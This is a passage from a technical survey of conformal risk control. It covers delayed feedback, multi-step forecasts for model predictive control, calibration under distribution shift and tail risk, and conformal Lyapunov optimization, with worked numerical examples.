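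The user must also choose the kernel, including the features it compares. Zecchin and Simeone's four experiments used recent demand, internal model features, location and confidence, all plausible guides to difficulty. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the localized threshold to the search for the best input to an unknown function, and there too the kernel determines which threshold functions are possible. Lai and Raskutti automate part of the choice by running five kernel widths in parallel and shifting weight between them according to set size and misses. Their method requires the true answer, to check which of the five sets contained it, whereas L-ARC needs only the loss of the set it used. Their guarantee also relies on the strong assumption that some fixed mix of the five would have a miss probability of at most α in every round.

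Even obtaining the loss can take a lot of work. Someone has to outline the tumour in an image before the loss can be computed. In the beam experiment, the loss compares the best beam in the prediction set with the best of all 11, so measuring it exactly requires trying every beam, which the prediction set was meant to avoid.

*Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) addresses late and missing feedback for a single threshold. If every loss arrives within d rounds, the average loss differs from α by at most Smax/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T. With the mushroom app's step of 0.05, a maximum delay of 150 and 10,000 photographs, this bound is about 0.017, most of it due to the delay.

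Users can often follow up only a few pending cases at a time. Wang and Simeone choose at random which cases to follow and for how long, then give each loss that arrives extra weight to make up for those that never do. With T rounds, a maximum delay of d, and at most K cases followed at a time, their worst-case bound on the expected average loss shrinks roughly as (d/T) to the power K/(K + 1). Following about ln(T/d) cases at a time is enough to match the rate with unlimited follow-up, up to a constant factor. For 20,000 rounds and a maximum delay of 100, that is about five pending cases instead of 101.

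The experiments used the same kinds of tumour and beam data. On the tumour images, with an average delay of 32 rounds, the method approached the 10% target faster as K grew, while a simple queue of the most recent cases needed a capacity of at least 8. On the beam data, with an average delay of 20 rounds, scarce feedback led to larger sets. They contained about 7 of the 11 beams at K = 1, but were roughly the same size as with unlimited feedback once K reached 8.

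Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for L-ARC. The extra weights would multiply the bumps as well as the changes in c, so if the user followed up 5% of cases, a single observed miss would raise the local threshold as much as twenty ordinary misses.

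## Multi-step forecasts and model predictive control

Controllers often act on forecasts several steps ahead, when very different outcomes can be possible. Suppose the vehicle in front of a self-driving car is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction, and will end up 9 to 11 metres to that side. A forecaster trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the two, which is straight ahead. An interval around that prediction has to stretch from −11 to +11 metres to cover both turns. The vehicle can end up in only 4 of those 22 metres, but the interval also covers the empty road in the middle, which the self-driving car could otherwise use.

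In *Forking Uncertainties*, Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024) propose a calibration method for such cases called probabilistic time series-conformal risk prediction (PTS-CRC). They use its prediction sets for model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller chooses actions by forecasting their consequences over a time horizon.

### Splitting the error budget

*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) presents an older method that gives an interval for each of the H steps in a forecast. It aims for all H intervals to contain the true values at once with probability at least 1 − α. The steps within a series depend on each other and are not exchangeable, so the method treats each whole series as one case and needs many series. At each step, it ranks the forecast errors of m calibration series from smallest to largest and uses the error at rank (m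 + 1)(1 − α/H), rounded up, as the half-width of the interval.

With ten steps and α = 0.1, the interval at each step may miss with probability 0.01. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the ten probabilities, 0.1. But this bound is close to the true chance only if misses rarely fall in the same series. Forecast errors tend to persist, so a series with one miss often has several, and the intervals are wider than necessary. For Gaussian errors, going from 90% to 99% coverage at each step widens the intervals by 57%.

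Stankevičiūtė and colleagues tested the method on ten-step forecasts of brain-activity recordings. With a split budget, the intervals covered the whole trajectory 96.5% of the time, above the 90% target. Without splitting, joint coverage was 59.4%. Independent misses at a 10% rate would have given about 35%, so the errors clustered. The split-budget intervals were nearly three times as wide as those of a neural network that predicts quantiles directly, but that network covered only 48% of trajectories.

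Long horizons also require more data. The rank cannot exceed m, so m must be at least H/α − 1. At α = 0.1, one step requires 9 calibration series, ten steps require 99 and fifty require 499. A test on COVID-19 cases had a fifty-day horizon but only 100 series left for calibration. The rule as written would return infinitely wide intervals here, yet the reported intervals had a finite average width of 734 cases and joint coverage of 89.7%. Even setting each step's interval by the largest of the 100 errors would guarantee joint coverage of only about 50%, so the theorem does not explain the reported coverage.

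*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls this kind of summing naive and uses a tighter bound on the whole trajectory. One way to avoid splitting the allowed error rate across steps is to give each trajectory a single score, such as its largest error at any step. With ten independent Gaussian errors, the 90% cut-off for that score is 2.56 standard deviations, barely below the 2.58 from splitting. If the error is the same at every step, the cut-off falls to 1.64.

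### Calibrating around sampled trajectories

PTS-CRC also scores whole trajectories, but it compares them with several possible futures. It works with any forecaster that can produce random samples, even one that cannot state their probabilities. Given the history x, the forecaster draws M future trajectories, called prototypes. In the version that Simeone and colleagues describe, the score of a candidate trajectory y is its squared distance to the nearest prototype:

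s(x,y) = min over m of ‖y − ŷ(m)‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared errors over all the steps. The prediction set contains every trajectory whose score is at most τ, so it consists of a region around each prototype. CRC then chooses τ from held-out episodes, each made up of a history and the trajectory that followed it. At the junction, prototypes at the centres of the two branches give two intervals of 2 metres each and leave the middle free.

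This helps only if the prototypes include every branch that matters. Suppose the vehicle turns right 10% of the time and the forecaster assigns that turn the correct probability. With ten prototypes, the chance that none turns right is 35%, so in 3.5% of episodes the vehicle takes a branch missing from the sample. At α = 0.1, these episodes use up a third of the error budget. At α = 0.03 they exceed it, so the regions around the left-turn prototypes have to grow until they reach the right-hand branch, again covering the space between the branches. With thirty prototypes, the share of such episodes falls to 0.4%. If the forecaster gives right turns zero probability, more samples do not help and the sets become large.

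The choice of distance also affects the controller. With the squared distance, 90% coverage of ten independent Gaussian errors around a single prototype requires a radius of 4.0 standard deviations. The whole deviation may fall in one step, so the set allows an error of up to 4.0 at any single step, but the average error over the ten steps can be at most 1.26. Under budget splitting, both limits are 2.58. The squared distance therefore suits limits on a total or an average, such as interference over a period, better than a minimum gap that a car must keep at every moment.

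CRC also allows losses other than a miss of the whole trajectory, such as the share of steps at which the true value lies outside the set. Missing one step in ten would then give a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, and the sets could be smaller. Whether such misses are acceptable depends on the task. *TRACE-CRC* (2026), a method for forecasting wireless channels, uses a loss that counts trajectory-level failures.

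### From prediction sets to actions

The controller should choose the action u with the best return, subject to the expected-cost limit E[R(u,y)] ≤ α. Substituting a single forecast for the unknown y does not guarantee that the limit holds, and optimization makes a violation more likely because it favours actions whose cost the forecast underestimates.

Simeone and colleagues replace the expected cost with the worst cost over the prediction set, and require that it be at most some level γ. If the set contains the true trajectory with probability at least 1 − β, the cost is at most γ with at least that probability. This holds whichever action the controller picks, because the limit applies to every trajectory in the set. When the trajectory falls outside the set, the cost can be as high as its ceiling B, so

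expected cost ≤ γ + β(B − γ).

With B = 1 and α = 0.1, a limit of γ = 0.05 permits a miss rate β of about 5.3%, and a limit of 0.02 permits about 8.2%. A lower γ thus allows smaller sets. The user can choose the pair of γ and β that gives the best return, but should fix it before calibration, since choosing it after seeing the sets can invalidate the coverage.

The scheme also needs an action that meets the limit for every trajectory in the set. A radio transmitter can always switch off, but a car in dense traffic, like the robot in a crowd, may have no safe option. A larger prediction set then makes the planning problem infeasible instead of making the car safer.

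An open-loop controller fixes all its actions at the start, while a closed-loop controller observes what has happened and replans at each step. At the junction, a closed-loop controller can stop planning for the left branch once the vehicle starts to turn right. *Forking Uncertainties* covers both kinds of control, with constraints on the policy's average quality or safety.

Average constraints are convenient in closed loop because expectations add up. If the expected cost is at most α at every step, the expected average over the episode is also at most α, however strongly the steps depend on each other. This guarantee requires calibration data that match the situation at each replanning step, and it does not ensure that a whole episode will pass without a violation. To limit the chance of any violation in ten steps to 10%, the user would need something like the split budget again, with 1%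 for each step.

### Power control in shared spectrum

Zecchin, Park and Simeone tested PTS-CRC on wireless networking tasks. In one, described in a post from King's College London (2023), an unlicensed transmitter shares spectrum with a licensed user and must send data as fast as possible while limiting the interference it causes. That interference depends on the future strength of the channel to the licensed receiver. Compared with the split-budget method of Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, PTS-CRC allowed a higher communication rate, and *Forking Uncertainties* reports more informative sets and larger returns across all the tasks.

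That baseline differs from PTS-CRC in using a single forecast and in splitting the error budget. Simeone and colleagues later tested the first difference alone. They used the same forecaster and the same squared distance over the whole trajectory, and changed only whether the score used one prediction or several samples. The version with several samples allowed markedly more transmit power. Their chart shows a single realization of the channel, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of the average gain.

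A simple example shows how such an improvement can arise. Suppose the channel gain stays at 1 with probability 90% and drops to 0.1 otherwise, and the permitted miss rate is 5%. The average forecast is 0.91. A symmetric interval around that average must reach down to 0.1, so it also reaches up to 1.72, a value that never occurs, and the transmitter must keep its interference acceptable even there. A set with a separate branch for each outcome ends at 1 and allows 72% more power. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 0.55 and the symmetric interval also ends at 1. The two-branch set is still much smaller, but it allows no extra power, because only the highest channel gain in the set limits the transmitter's power.

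### When actions change the data

The guarantee requires episodes in deployment to be exchangeable with those used for calibration. Power control is a favourable case because the channel does not respond to the transmitter's power, so recordings made under one controller remain valid for another. In driving, however, road users respond to the car. If engineers calibrate on recordings of a cautious car and then deploy a bolder one, pedestrians may hesitate or change course in ways the recordings do not contain. Recalibrating on new recordings changes the prediction sets, which changes how the car drives and therefore how pedestrians behave.

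In 2026, Wang, Feng and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University addressed this problem for agents whose random behaviour depends partly on the state of the controlled system. Their predictor learns the agents' trajectories from offline data, and a region-wise robust form of conformal prediction is meant to keep the error guarantee valid when the controller's policy shifts the distribution.

Robust calibration reserves part of the error budget for the shift. If the new controller changes the probability of any event by at most ε, the expected loss rises by at most εB. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.04, the user calibrates to 0.06. If ε reaches 0.1, the shift uses up the whole budget. Estimating ε is difficult because offline data provide little information about how people react to a controller they have not encountered.

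Shifts that only change how often each situation occurs are easier to handle. In *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025) study a version of CRC that reweights the calibration cases to correct for such shifts. Like the reweighting behind L-ARC's localized guarantee, it assumes that the distribution of outcomes in a given situation stays the same, but pedestrians who react may change that distribution.

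Preciado (2026) draws the same boundary in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*. He freezes the forecaster and controller, changes the mix of situations, and checks whether the controller's estimate of its own plan's value remains unbiased. On 100,000 new simulated episodes, he could not certify the uncorrected forecaster at a tolerance of 0.04 for any of the velocity shifts tested, but two corrected versions passed for all of them. A generic correction reduced the expected cost by 3.2%, while one designed around the controller's decisions reduced it by 2.6%. His tests use plans fixed in advance, and he explicitly claims no guarantee for closed-loop control or for arbitrary shifts that the policy causes.

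### Controlling the worst outcomes

Even without shift, a limit on expected cost allows rare severe failures. Suppose the cost is 0.05 in 95% of episodes and 1 in the other 5%. The average is 0.0975, which meets a target of 0.1, but the worst tenth of episodes average 0.525. As always with CRC, an unlucky calibration set can also leave the overall average above the target.

The average loss over the worst tenth of cases is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 90% level. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends CRC to CVaR and related measures. Eom and Ersal write the tail risk as a weighted average in which each loss in the worst tenth has weight 10 and every other loss has weight 0. Weighted CRC then selects the threshold, assigning the next case the maximum weight and the maximum loss.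 The planner turns the calibrated forecast error into a safety margin around obstacles.

Controlling CVaR takes far more calibration data than ordinary CRC. With 99 calibration cases and a loss bound of B = 1, the allowance for the unseen case grows from 0.01 in ordinary CRC to about 0.092 (10/109) for CVaR at the 90% level, which would use up nearly all of a risk target of 0.1.

The weights also depend on the unknown distribution of the loss, which Eom and Ersal estimate from a separate sample. If the estimated cut-off is too low and 15% of losses lie above it, the method controls the average of the worst 15%, which is lower than the average of the worst 10%. The guarantee therefore depends on a good estimate of the tail, even though the paper's title includes the term "distribution-free". In simulated obstacle avoidance with a wrongly specified uncertainty model, the method was safer than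 a standard risk-aware controller and took less time to compute. The constraint applies separately to each step in the forecast, so it does not limit the tail risk of the trajectory as a whole.

### Long-run constraints on resource allocation

Binucci, Simeone and Banelli (2025), in *Conformal Lyapunov Optimization*, use an online method instead. They consider a network of devices that send images to servers for analysis. The network chooses transmission power, routes and servers to save energy and avoid imprecise results, while keeping the average share of missed object pixels near a target r. In each time slot, standard Lyapunov optimization chooses the decision that best balances current cost against the length of the queues. It can meet the reliability target on average over many possible runs, but a particular run may miss it.

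The new method groups time slots into frames. Within a frame, it holds a confidence threshold θ fixed and applies Lyapunov optimization to everything else. At the end, it looks at the frame's average loss and updates

θ ← θ + η(r − average loss in the frame).

A lower θ marks more pixels as part of the object, so this is the ARC rule with the direction of the threshold reversed. The same sum as for ARC, over F frames that each contain at least one decision, gives

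average loss − r = (θ at the start − θ at the end) / (ηF).

With the settings used in the experiments (η = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0.5), the average loss exceeds the target by less than 2/F, which is 0.002 after 1,000 frames. Binucci and colleagues print the bound with the signs of the thresholds reversed. The printed bound still holds for a run that starts at 0.5, but a run that starts at 1 can violate it.

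Like ARC's, this bound holds for any data, including data that depend on the network's decisions, but it requires feedback on the actual losses. It also requires a safe extreme, which exists here because the server can mark every pixel. The average weights every frame equally, so a frame with two images counts as much as one with twenty. A network that fails mostly in busy periods can therefore miss more than a fraction r of the pixels in its typical image.

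Shorter frames allow more updates and faster convergence to the target, but longer frames reduce the bound on energy and imprecision, which assumes i.i.d. conditions. Binucci and colleagues tested the method on street scenes, where the task was to outline cars, using 50-millisecond slots. At a target of 15% missed pixels, longer frames gave higher precision and slower convergence.

Binucci and colleagues then compared their method with standard Lyapunov optimization at a 13% target, in a simulation where the rate of new images changed over time. Their method stayed within its bound, while the standard method often exceeded it, and did so more often as the bound tightened. But the standard method was more precise for the same energy. To keep the computation manageable, they had restricted the standard method to one threshold for all users, chosen from nine values, so the stricter guarantee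 may reduce precision by more than they measured.
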